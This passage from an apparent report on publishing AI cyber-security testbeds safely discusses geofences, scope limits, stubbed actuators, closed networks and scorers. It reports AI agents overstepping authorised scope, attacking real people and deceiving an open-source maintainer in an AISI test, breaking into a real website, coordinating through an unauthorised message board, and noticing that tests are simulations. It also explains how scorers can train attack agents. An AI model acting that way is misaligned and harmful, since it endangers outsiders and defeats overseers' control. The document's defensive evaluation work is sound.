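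Manufacturers interpret the older limits differently. According to Make's *GPS Units Disable Themselves If They Go Faster Than 1,200 MPH*, some receivers shut down when they exceed either limit and others only when they exceed both. The stricter kind would shut down on a slow weather balloon at 30,000 metres, although the balloon poses no missile risk.

Software enforces the limits, so people who write their own receiver software can leave them out. *Updates on using an RTL-SDR for GPS on a High Powered Rocket* makes this point about open-source receivers. *Demonstration of a Space Capable Miniature Dual Frequency GNSS Receiver*, by Lightsey, Humphreys and colleagues, describes a low-cost software receiver that university engineers flew on a research rocket in 2012. By 2017 a rocket enthusiast had adapted code from a textbook, fixed numerous bugs, and tracked a flight from the ground to its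 highest point, according to a GNU Radio account (2017). The enthusiast had not yet achieved real-time tracking, which a guided missile would need.

So the limits stop someone who can only buy an ordinary receiver and fit it to a missile, but not someone who can program one. These cases show that honest rocket builders had to do extra work, but not whether the limits ever delayed a weapons programme.

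### Drone geofencing

The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced geofencing in its drones in 2013. Fortune (2015) explained that the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. In some zones, a user with a verified account could unlock the drone and fly anyway.

Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, tested how pilots responded. They placed a radio receiver on a roof in Tampa, Florida, for 19 days in 2018 and analysed 258 detections of DJI drones. Some detections fell within more than one type of zone.

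| Type of zone | What the pilot needed in order to fly | Detections inside |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Approval from DJI | 0 |
| Authorization | A verified account | 2 |
| Enhanced warning | A tap to override the restriction | 129 |
| Warning | Nothing; the app showed a message | 227 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing worked only where it both warned the pilot and restricted flight. The pattern they found fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the zones covered different places and nobody knows how many pilots would have flown in the restricted ones if they could. A pilot who had tampered with the geofence might also have hidden the drone from the receiver.

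In January 2025 DJI turned its restricted zones in the United States into enhanced warning zones, which pilots can override themselves. It had begun similar changes in Europe a year earlier. In November DJI (2025) extended the policy to the rest of the world and said it would close its unlocking service in early 2026.

DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the pilot responsible and had never required geofencing. DJI's map did not always match the official one. Legitimate users, including emergency services, could get instant permission from the aviation authority but then had to wait for DJI to review their request by hand. DJI also said geofencing had always been an educational tool, and reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe, though it gave no figures. Its former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, disagreed. IDGA reports that he expected a potentially enormous effect on safety,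 especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

Geofencing had not kept every drone away. Commercial UAV News reports that Dedrone, a drone-detection company, counted more than 12,600 drones in no-fly zones around American events in 2024, before the change. Judging geofencing's success would also require knowing how many flights it prevented.

The delays are the most relevant part of this history for a testbed's publisher. A strict limit with an approval process for exceptions needs staff for as long as people use the product. Even DJI, a large company, gave the process up, and a university group whose grant has ended may have nobody to answer requests.

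### Target lists in penetration-testing tools

Penetration testers agree with their client on a scope, which lists the systems they may attack and the methods they may use. Some tools can enforce part of the scope automatically. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) describes NeuroSploit, an open-source tool that refuses any target not on its list. Before checking a target, it converts alternative spellings of the address to a standard form. It also blocks redirects to private addresses. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) says that agents commonly fail by following a redirect or a name lookup to a machine outside the scope.

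The pumping station's validator avoids these complications because its targets are names that the simulator made up. A tool for real networks has to translate a human agreement into addresses, which can lose some of the agreement. As an example, *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) turns an engagement letter covering all of a website's subdomains into a rule about destination addresses and ports. Its formal rules have no separate condition for the dates and times when testing is allowed, although real engagements often need one.

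Other tools state the scope only in written instructions to a language model. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models obey such instructions. It used 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated rule, and ran each model 180 times with the rules in place. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Agents would probably break fewer rules in ordinary work, where a permitted route to the goal often exists. An AI judge assessed the runs in which the agent did not complete the task, and an audit found that the judge sometimes reported violations where there were none.

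In one of these tasks, the agent has an ordinary helpdesk account and must look for a secret code in a restricted ticket. The rules forbid changing a ticket's owner, but the agent can read the code only by reassigning the ticket to itself. *ScopeJudge* (2026) uses the same example to argue that a fixed list of web addresses cannot capture every rule. An action schema could capture this rule by offering "read ticket" and leaving out "reassign ticket".

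Human supervision does not reliably keep a model within its authorised scope. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a tester who asked a model to check two authorised parts of a network. The model found another part and tested that too. In another session, the model suggested an unauthorised network and the tester selected it. The model later recognised that the network was outside the original scope, but carried on because the tester had approved it.

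Limits enforced in code work much better against agents. Ramos Silva and Burke tested DroneServer's geofence in simulated flights, making 110 attempts to get a model to fly out of bounds. The models declined in 48 trials, the server blocked the command in the other 62, and no aircraft left its zone. A weaker safeguard required the model to confirm dangerous commands by sending back a one-time code. When the model's input contained a planted instruction to cut the motors, the model sent back the code and cut them. During testing, the researchers also found and fixed a bug in the altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence.

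All these limits restrain the agent, not the person who runs it. NeuroSploit's user writes the target list, so an attacker can add a victim to it. Whoever runs DroneServer can remove the geofence, or use the open-source project it grew out of, which has no geofence on the server. A testbed's validator has the same weakness unless the publisher runs it, so a validator released as open code mainly prevents accidents.

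### What researchers lose

Most obviously, these limits can prevent people from testing an agent on their own network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents on a live university network, with instructions that listed the public and private address ranges they were allowed to test. The pumping station's schema would have ruled out this experiment. It would also prevent a water utility from testing how well a defending agent handles the utility's own layout, which may be the question that matters most to the utility.

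A publisher can recover some of this with an importer that keeps the shape of a user's network but replaces every name and address with generated ones. Actions could still refer only to objects the simulator had created. However, an attacker with a map of a victim's network could use the importer to rehearse an attack, so the publisher would give up much of the scenario schema's protection. The attacker would still need executors to carry out the attack.

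A closed list of actions also changes what an experiment measures. An agent that picks "move to host" from a menu shows that it can plan, but not that it can write the commands. This difference mattered greatly in the Incalmo experiments. Results from a restricted testbed could therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it is. They could also hide an agent's ability to invent attacks that the testbed's designers didn't list.

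Because the code is open, a researcher who needs real addresses can delete the validator in an hour, just as an attacker can, so the validator hinders research very little. By contrast, omitting the executor adds 130 hours of work for every legitimate group.

Happe and colleagues recommend that toolmakers publish a safety review that lists the actions a tool will refuse and those it cannot reliably refuse, and analyzes how others might modify the tool. For the pumping station, the publisher would have to state that someone could delete the validator in about an hour, and that an adapter could connect pump 1 to a real pump without violating the schema.

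## Stubbed actuators and closed networks

The validator described in the previous section decides whether a testbed accepts an action, and another component carries out the accepted actions. In a published testbed, that component can be a stub, which returns a plausible reply but has no effect outside the testbed.

Suppose the pumping station's agent sends "set pump 1 to half speed". The testbed checks the action and logs it. In the laboratory's private version, a driver would then send a message to the pump's controller. In the published version, the stub sends the agent a reply, such as "pump 1 running at 50%", without opening a network connection, so no real pump changes speed. The log still records what the agent tried to do, which is all the researchers need in many experiments.

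### Where a stub gets its replies

Ten minutes later, the agent reads the water level. Suppose the tank has an area of 50 square metres and the water was 2.00 metres deep at the start. Water flows in at 0.10 cubic metres a second, and pump 1 removes it at the same rate at full speed. At half speed the pump removes 0.05 cubic metres a second, so the level should rise by 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001 metres a second, or 0.60 metres in ten minutes.

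| Source of the reply | Level it might give | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 2.00 m | Ignores what the agent did |
| Simulated state | 2.60 m | Covers only what the designers modelled |
| Language model | 2.4 m, then 2.3 m a minute later | Can contradict itself and the physics |

Fixed replies are enough to test whether an agent will attempt something. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2024, gives models harmful tasks to carry out with synthetic tools. An agent can "send" a fraudulent email, but no mail server receives it. The benchmark measures whether the model refuses and, if it doesn't, whether it can still complete a multi-step task.

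Recorded readings can fool people for a while. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) notes that the Stuxnet malware replayed normal data to the operators of Iranian centrifuges while it damaged the machines. But recorded readings don't respond to an agent's actions, so an unchanged reading after the agent halves a pump's speed could reveal the recording.

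A simulated state solves this by keeping a record that each action updates. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates services this way. AISI built it to detect early signs that models can copy themselves to new machines, which partly depends on obtaining computing power. With a simulated cloud provider, an agent can go through the steps of renting a server without spending money or getting a real server. But the designers have to write every service in advance, and an agent that tries something they didn't foresee gets an error.

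A language model can answer almost any request without such preparation. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues published in 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate the tools' replies. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures it found would also have been failures in the real world.

AISI used the same method in 2026, after one of its own tests went wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) never executed the tested models' tool calls. A simulator with no internet access wrote all the replies, based partly on transcripts of the original test.

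Replies from a language model are harder to reproduce than the other kinds because they can differ from run to run and the model may no longer be available to other groups. They are also weak evidence of whether an attack would have worked. If an agent writes a faulty exploit and the simulator replies that it succeeded, researchers can conclude only that the agent was willing to try. To measure ability, they need a simulated state with accurate rules, or real software on a closed network.

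### Plants, drones and robots without their drivers

A publisher can release a simulated plant, drone or robot without the driver that would connect it to hardware. An attacker then has to supply the driver, which may be easy.

Many simulators use one interface for simulated and real hardware. In the pumping station, the agent's code might call a function named "set pump speed". The stub changes a number in response, while the laboratory's driver sends a message to a controller. Anyone who writes a module with the same function name can use it in place of the stub without changing the rest of the testbed.

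Robotics software makes it easy to swap simulated hardware for real hardware. In ros2_control, a common open-source framework, a robot's description file names the module that handles the hardware, so a user can switch from a mock arm to a real one largely by changing that entry. Open-source drone autopilots such as PX4 go further and run the same flight code in a simulator and on an aircraft. DroneServer, the system from the previous section, flew simulated and real quadcopters through one interface. If a publisher leaves the driver out of a drone simulator, anyone can usually download one.

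Researchers want the simulation and the hardware to share an interface because it helps them diagnose failures. If an agent does well in simulation but fails on the bench, they can look for the cause in the hardware or the physics, because the agent's code is the same in both. A publisher could make the stub harder to replace by giving the simulation a different interface, for example one that sets all the pumps together once per simulated minute. But then every honest laboratory would have to write a translator too, and any failed test might be the translator's fault.

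Industrial plants are a special case because much of their equipment is old. Malikussaid and Sutiyo explain that Modbus and DNP3, two protocols from 1979 and 1993 that many plants still use, cannot check who sent a command. A controller that uses them obeys any device on its network. A driver for such equipment is therefore simple, and public toolkits such as MITRE's already include the commands.

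An attacker is more likely to lack access to the plant's network, or knowledge of which commands would do damage there, than the software to send them. In Queensland in 2000, a former employee with a laptop, a radio transmitter and knowledge of the system's weaknesses released about a million litres of sewage into parks and rivers. In 2023 a group linked to Iran broke into the controllers of American water systems, often with default passwords. According to Malikussaid and Sutiyo, it defaced the operators' screens. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that knowledge of the process matters more than the software that sends the commands.

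For an old plant, the executor may be a few lines of code, and the plan may be the valuable part. This is roughly the reverse of the Incalmo result, in which language models could plan but executors were scarce.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo's experiments show how a simulator could produce such a plan. They trained an attacking agent to disrupt a simulated process as much as possible without setting off a detector, and retrained the detector on each new attack. They tested this method on a standard model of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman Process, and on a water-treatment benchmark, and report that it significantly improved detection of new attacks. The research needs no driver for real equipment, but the attacker's output can be a series of ordinary commands, each of which a basic firewall would let through.

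That series is of little use against any particular site if the simulated plant is generic, but it could be close to a usable plan if the publisher has matched the tank sizes, pump curves and alarm limits to a real utility. For physical systems, a publisher should therefore worry more about the numbers in the scenario file than about the driver. A real plant drifts from its model as equipment wears, which would gradually make a stored attack less effective. However, Malikussaid and Sutiyo warn that attackers can also hide in the differences between the plant and an outdated model.

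Stubs for physical equipment also tend to carry out every command instantly and without fail, whereas a real valve takes time to close and sometimes sticks. If 1 command in 50 fails and the defending agent sends 200 a day, about 4 a day will have no effect, and an agent trained on a stub that never fails will not have learned to check whether its commands worked. The publisher can add delays, failures and worn parts to the simulation at almost no risk, much as the CRATE researchers added false alerts.

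### Models that recognise a stub

An agent may notice that its surroundings are fake. This matters a great deal in a test of whether an agent will respect limits when real people could get hurt, but hardly matters in a test of whether a defender can keep the water between two levels, because that task is the same either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to investigate this second question. Each scenario set a cybersecurity challenge with a defined target and began with a summary of failed earlier attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party that the task did not cover. They also checked the models' reasoning for statements that the tool results were fabricated.

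| Model | Tried to attack an outside party | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | under 10% |

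GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high, because a model that has concluded that nothing is real might behave better on a live network. The low figures for newer Anthropic models could be too low, because those models often suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended) and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs, but it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards.

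Some of the clues were technical. In one run, Mythos 5 examined a security certificate, decided that no simulator could have it, and concluded that it was connected to the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In another, it concluded that the site's contents were made up. Opus 5 considered checking whether a certificate was cryptographically valid, then realised that the result might be made up too. Real software on a closed network leaves fewer such clues, because calculations are correct and files stay where the agent put them.

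Researchers can also choose a measure that depends less on what the agent believes. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra's attacks broke the limits of its task even inside the simulation. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes make this claim falsely, as Mythos 5 did in July about a real person.

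### Network access as a cyber agent's actuator

An agent that types its own commands uses the network connection as its actuator and can affect the world without a motor driver. If the testbed has no route out, even a powerful attack tool can reach only the machines inside it, but an open connection lets the agent reach anything on the internet, regardless of the task description.

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a July 2026 test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

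In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Most were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents used the connection AISI had given them, and none broke out of its sandbox (the isolated machine it ran on) or tried to.

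The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The evaluation itself had no monitoring, but on the morning of the 28th general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all its users, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

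AISI named several causes besides the open connection and the missing monitoring. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go out of bounds to solve the task, though some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but left internet use open. AISI also admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

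*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought it obvious that the models should not have had access to the open internet, especially after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI defended the decision by saying that such settings were common practice in testing frontier models, which also means that other testers were running the same risk.

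### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

The agents had no rule about internet use, so adding one might fix the problem. AISI tested something close to this by replaying the incident with simulated tools, because replaying it on a live network would have been reckless.

Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the original record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model uses as memory, adding facts that showed the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. With 16 such additions, it went on attacking in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. After they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

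The researchers note that a rule in the task prompt might carry more weight than one in a summary. Even so, a failure rate of 3 in 25 (12%) is far too high for the only barrier between an agent and the public. AISI (2026) agrees, and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

By 1 October AISI had made the three changes it had promised, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during evaluations, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests while making these changes and could now resume most of its work. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*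 (2026).

AISI also promised a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues say AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for this purpose, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by the end of November. Anthropic's analysis is separate from AISI's, but Anthropic developed the model that took most of the actions.

### Networks that were only supposed to be closed

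Another incident that summer is a better warning for people who publish testbeds, because the testers had intended to keep the network closed. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models, told the agents they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target in one challenge happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. The model also found and used credentials for operating the site.

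A publisher can easily prevent the names of simulated machines from matching real ones. Internet standards bodies have reserved a few endings, including ".test", that no real website can use, so the scenario generator can give every machine a name with one of those endings. The testbed should also try to reach an outside address before each run, and refuse to start if it succeeds. A check of this kind would have exposed the false information that Irregular's agents were given about their network.

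METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. Besides the Anthropic breaches, Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents with models from Meta and Google. An initial scan by METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during METR's own evaluations. These reports come from organisations that looked for incidents and chose to publish, so they can't show how common such incidents are.

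### Default settings for a published testbed

Most users of a published testbed will run it with its default settings. Few have a security team like AISI's, so the defaults need to work without one.

| Default | How it works | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic blocked | A firewall outside the agent's machine drops everything not addressed to the testbed | Live websites and services |
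| Local copies of packages | A read-only store of software, filled before the run | Anything the publisher left out |
| No live credentials | Passwords and keys that work only inside the testbed | Tests with real accounts |
| Stop condition | The run ends at a set limit, or when the agent tries to reach an outside address | The rest of that run |

The firewall has to be outside the agent's machine because an agent with administrator rights could switch off one inside it. Ordinary software containers, which share parts of the host computer's operating system, may not be enough to contain an agent. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape from such containers. Agents that use a commercial language model need some connection to its vendor, but the program that calls the model can run outside the sandbox and exchange only commands and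 results with it.

Local copies of packages remove the best practical reason for opening the network, since AISI's agents had internet access partly to download tools. A list of approved websites is riskier, though it looks easier, because many such lists would include GitHub, which offers useful software but also lets visitors open accounts and contact strangers. The most serious behaviour in July took place on GitHub. A package store that the publisher fills in advance provides the software without allowing contact with strangers. The store should not fetch missing packages on request, because that would create a route to the internet.

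Credentials can reach an agent in unexpected ways. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Researchers can't control which credentials others expose, but they can avoid copying their own keys into the sandbox, where many programs look for them by default. If a test needs keys, the Australian government guidance *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived ones that staff can revoke quickly. Sandboxes can also leak facts. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, who was operating it, and some of the operator's recent research activity, despite precautions.

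The stop condition addresses the delay in July, when the activity began up to three days before anyone noticed. An automatic rule could have ended a run at the first forbidden connection. But ordinary programs also contact outside servers, for example to check for updates, so a strict rule would end many runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. The publisher can turn off update checks beforehand and have the testbed record which program made each attempt. A researcher who wants to see what an agent would do next can send forbidden requests to a stub instead of stopping the run. Under the Australian guidance, operators should also test their emergency shutdown, which few people would think to do with a downloaded benchmark unless the instructions included it.

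A publisher should also make sure that the task can be solved inside the testbed, because faulty prompts pushed some of AISI's agents towards the outside. AISI's open-source framework, *Inspect Cyber*, encourages this check. It also describes each evaluation in two files, one for the task and one for the machines and networks it needs, so a reviewer can look for an open connection without reading the rest of the code.

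These defaults make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access can't search for documentation or a newly published tool, so a closed testbed may understate what a real attacker's agent could do. A stored copy of common manuals would restore some of the realism. Organisations that need a fuller measurement can deliberately open the connection and have somebody watch the test. AISI now requires its staff to justify opening it.

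### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The formula for operational uplift counts harm by attackers. It leaves out harm by honest users whose agents go astray, which a publisher has to estimate separately:

A = r · q · h

Here r is the number of runs per year with an open network, q is the probability that an agent harms an outsider in a run, and h is the average harm when it does. Nobody has a good general value for q. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), though the task was unusually hard, some prompts were faulty, and AISI found no harm.

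Suppose 50 research groups each run a published testbed 100 times with a similar model. If the network is open by default, about 1,050 runs would include unsanctioned actions at the July rate. If it is closed by default and users open it for 2% of runs, about 21 would. The closed default would prevent nearly all the incidents, and researchers who need an open network could still have one.

A closed-network setting does almost nothing against an attacker, who can edit the configuration file in a few minutes or copy the agent to a computer that is already online. Replacing an actuator's driver with a stub offers more protection if the real driver is hard to write, but very little for a drone whose driver is already public. So if a testbed includes working attack software, the publisher should decide whether to release that software on the assumption that attackers will run it on an open network.

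## Automatic scorers that can also train attackers

A scorer contains no attack code and needs no network connection, so none of the safeguards described so far affects it. But an attacker can still use one to improve an agent, because training requires knowing which attempts succeeded, and the scorer identifies them.

### The training loop

Suppose the attacking agent in the pumping-station testbed makes the tank overflow in 10% of its attempts. A malicious user runs it 1,000 times on different layouts, and the scorer marks 100 runs as successes. The user then trains the agent to imitate only those 100. If this raises the success rate to 15%, the next 1,000 attempts yield 150 successes to train on. The user can keep repeating this without understanding why the successful runs worked.

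The loop can't start if the agent never succeeds, because there are no successful attempts to keep. Trainers often get past this by first showing the agent examples from a stronger model, and published solutions can serve the same purpose.

The scorer also has to be accurate. If it wrongly passed 5% of the 900 failures, it would add 45 false successes to the 100 real ones, and 31% of the training examples would be failures. The Chinese company Xiaomi trains its MiMo models to reproduce known software bugs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that the scorer has to be accurate and deterministic and use little compute because it also serves as the training reward. Researchers want the same qualities in a benchmark, so a publisher can't easily make a scorer useless for training without also making it worse for research.

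Even an accurate scorer can reward the wrong behaviour. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that checking only the final answer ignores how the agent got it. On coding tasks, some of Xiaomi's agents downloaded a published fix instead of writing one. A publisher who closes such loopholes to get valid results also makes the scorer more useful for training.

### What eight GPU-hours can buy

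In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues measured how far an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent. They allowed 8 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), at a cost of less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder, a downloadable model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and got no help from people or stronger models.

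The benchmark was InterCode CTF, a set of tasks from a hacking contest for high-school students. In "capture the flag" contests, a player has to find a secret string, the flag, for example by breaking into a prepared system, so the scorer only has to compare the player's answer with the flag. The researchers used 54 tasks for development and kept 36 for the final test.

| Improvement | What the attacker does | What the budget allows |
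|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Runs the same task again until it succeeds | Up to 33 attempts of 20 steps |
| Longer attempts | Lets the agent take more steps | 5 attempts of 50 steps |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model turn its last failure into advice for the next attempt | Up to 15 refinements |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successes | One round of training and a few attempts |
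| Workflow refinement | Has the model rewrite the program that directs it | A few rewrites, at about 2 GPU-hours each |

The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. Prompt refinement helped most, and the best result was a relative improvement of more than 40%, which means a success rate above 81%.

Part of that gain comes from how the researchers counted successes. The improved agent got credit for a task if any of its attempts succeeded, while the baseline got only one attempt. An agent that solves a task half the time would solve it at least once in five independent attempts 97% of the time, even if it hadn't improved. Retries can still help a real attacker, but they don't require the publisher's scorer, because an attacker who breaks into a system usually knows it.

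Self-training matters more to a publisher because it improves the agent itself. The researchers trained the model on 33 successful runs from a single pass through the development tasks. The model then did better on the unseen test tasks, however many attempts it was allowed. Training it for longer made its attempts less varied, so extra attempts helped less.

### Training on collections of challenges

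In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger training set from 658 public hacking challenges. Their software turned each challenge into a working container in half a second on average, a job that can take an expert an hour by hand. Two large models attempted the challenges, sometimes with hints from contestants' published solutions. The researchers then trained smaller models on 486 of the successful runs.

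In *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same team trained a model without working challenges. One language model played the hacker, and another played the computer and could read a contestant's published solution. The researchers kept only the runs that ended with the right flag. They needed almost 20 times as many runs as in CTF-Dojo, but the gain was slightly larger. Withholding a testbed therefore doesn't prevent training if detailed accounts of its tasks are public.

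In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained PrivEsc-LLM, a model small enough for one consumer graphics card. The model had to gain full administrator control of a Linux computer, starting from an ordinary account. The scorer checked whether it had obtained a random secret that only an administrator could read.

A scorer doesn't have to run the agent's commands. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) pairs 8,504 plain-language requests with correct commands for security tools. Its scorer splits a model's command into the tool's name, options and other values, and compares each part with the correct answer. A nearly correct command gets partial credit, and the trainer needs no virtual machines. The researchers had already done the demanding work of running the reference commands in a sandbox to remove faulty ones.

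| Project | Trained model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Three hacking benchmarks | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3, 32 billion | The same three benchmarks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| PrivEsc-LLM | Qwen3, 4 billion | 12 administrator-access tasks | 40.8% | 93.3% |
| KaliBench | RedSage, 8 billion | Exactly correct commands, without manuals | 19.7% | 32.2% |

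The KaliBench gain nearly disappears when the model can read the tools' manuals. With manuals, the original model wrote 67.2% of commands exactly right, and the trained model wrote 69.4%. An attacker would gain far more by supplying the manuals than by training the model.

Training in an abstract simulator can be much faster. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the NASim simulator to run thousands of copies at once on a GPU. The new version simulates up to 80 times as many steps per second as earlier software, which made it practical to train agents for a billion steps on simulated networks of 40 computers.

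NASimJax leaves out real exploits, their timing, and any detection or response by defenders, so its speed is less alarming than it sounds. It produces a planner, which the Incalmo experiments suggest is the easiest part of an attack system to replace. The researchers tested their agents on unfamiliar networks only inside the simulator.

### Which countermeasures work

Publishers can try to keep a scorer useful for evaluation while making it harder to train with.

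| Countermeasure | Honest developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on a remote server | Can't train on the answers by accident | Can write a new scorer if the outcome is visible |
| Limits on attempts | Gets less precise results | Can't retry freely on the server |
| Hidden tasks | Gets a fairer final test | Can still train on similar tasks |
| Delayed results | Works more slowly | Can't retry quickly, but can still train |
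| Marker strings | Can exclude the data easily | Can ignore or delete them |

Remote scoring does little if users can run the task themselves. Anyone with the pumping-station simulator can see when the water passes the top of the tank and write a replacement scorer in one line of code. Some capture-the-flag challenges store the flag as a hash, a scrambled form that can confirm a guess but is impractical to reverse. This hides the answer from readers, but a training program can still check each attempt against the hash.

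If the task also runs on the server, a limit of three attempts would prevent most of the retries in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but not self-training, which needed only one pass through the tasks. The limit would also hamper careful research such as that of Normann and colleagues, who ran each model ten times on every task to measure its reliability.

The server could instead return only a total score. A researcher would learn that an agent solved 21 of 36 tasks, but someone training an agent would not know which runs to keep. Wei and colleagues used a total of this kind to refine workflows in their experiment. The results improved overall but varied widely between rewrites, so a total weakens the training signal without removing it. The server would have to require the full set of tasks each time. Otherwise, users could submit one task at a time and learn each result. Researchers would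 also be unable to see which tasks their agent failed.

Delaying results by a week would make retries on the server impractical, but an attacker could submit 1,000 runs at once and train on the successes when the results arrive. Three rounds of training would take three weeks, a delay that a patient attacker can tolerate more easily than a student with a deadline.

Keeping test tasks secret does more to protect the test than to prevent people from training attackers. Normann and colleagues generated their own training tasks and kept the details of the 12 test tasks out of them. The model they trained, PrivEsc-LLM, failed 8 of 120 test runs, all on a kind of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of training. Hiding individual tasks therefore does little to stop an attacker who can generate similar ones. Hiding a whole kind of task may work better, but then defenders can't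 practise on it either.

### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that a publisher puts in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, researchers introduced the practice in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

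Developers have not followed it consistently. The same post reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the BIG-bench marker. This shows that text with the marker was in their training data, though it may have come from blog posts about the benchmark. Google filters by looking for the text of the benchmark questions, not the marker. That catches copies without a marker but can miss discussions of the benchmark that don't quote the questions. Developers could easily use both methods.

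Searching for text has other gaps. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for any run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that matches a benchmark, and acknowledges that this misses paraphrases and translations. The developers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only the 18 on which they report results. This protects their own scores but could leave other testbeds in the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, had entered the model's training data. The developers' routine monitoring missed them, and outsiders found them by inspecting the data.

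*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes hidden markers that would let a publisher prove that a model had trained on protected text. The markers could help in a dispute with a company, but not against a criminal who never releases the model.

Markers are meant to keep a benchmark's text out of a model's training data, so they also don't address the training loop, in which a model practises on the testbed. A reputable developer may train a model this way on purpose, as Xiaomi does with public software bugs. A publisher who objects should say so in the licence, though an attacker can ignore a licence or a marker.

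### Why defenders need the same scorers

Withholding the pumping station's scorer would make it harder to train the defender as well as the attacker, because the same line of code can provide the reward for both. The attacker earns 1 if the tank overflows and 0 if it doesn't, and the defender can earn 1 minus the attacker's reward.

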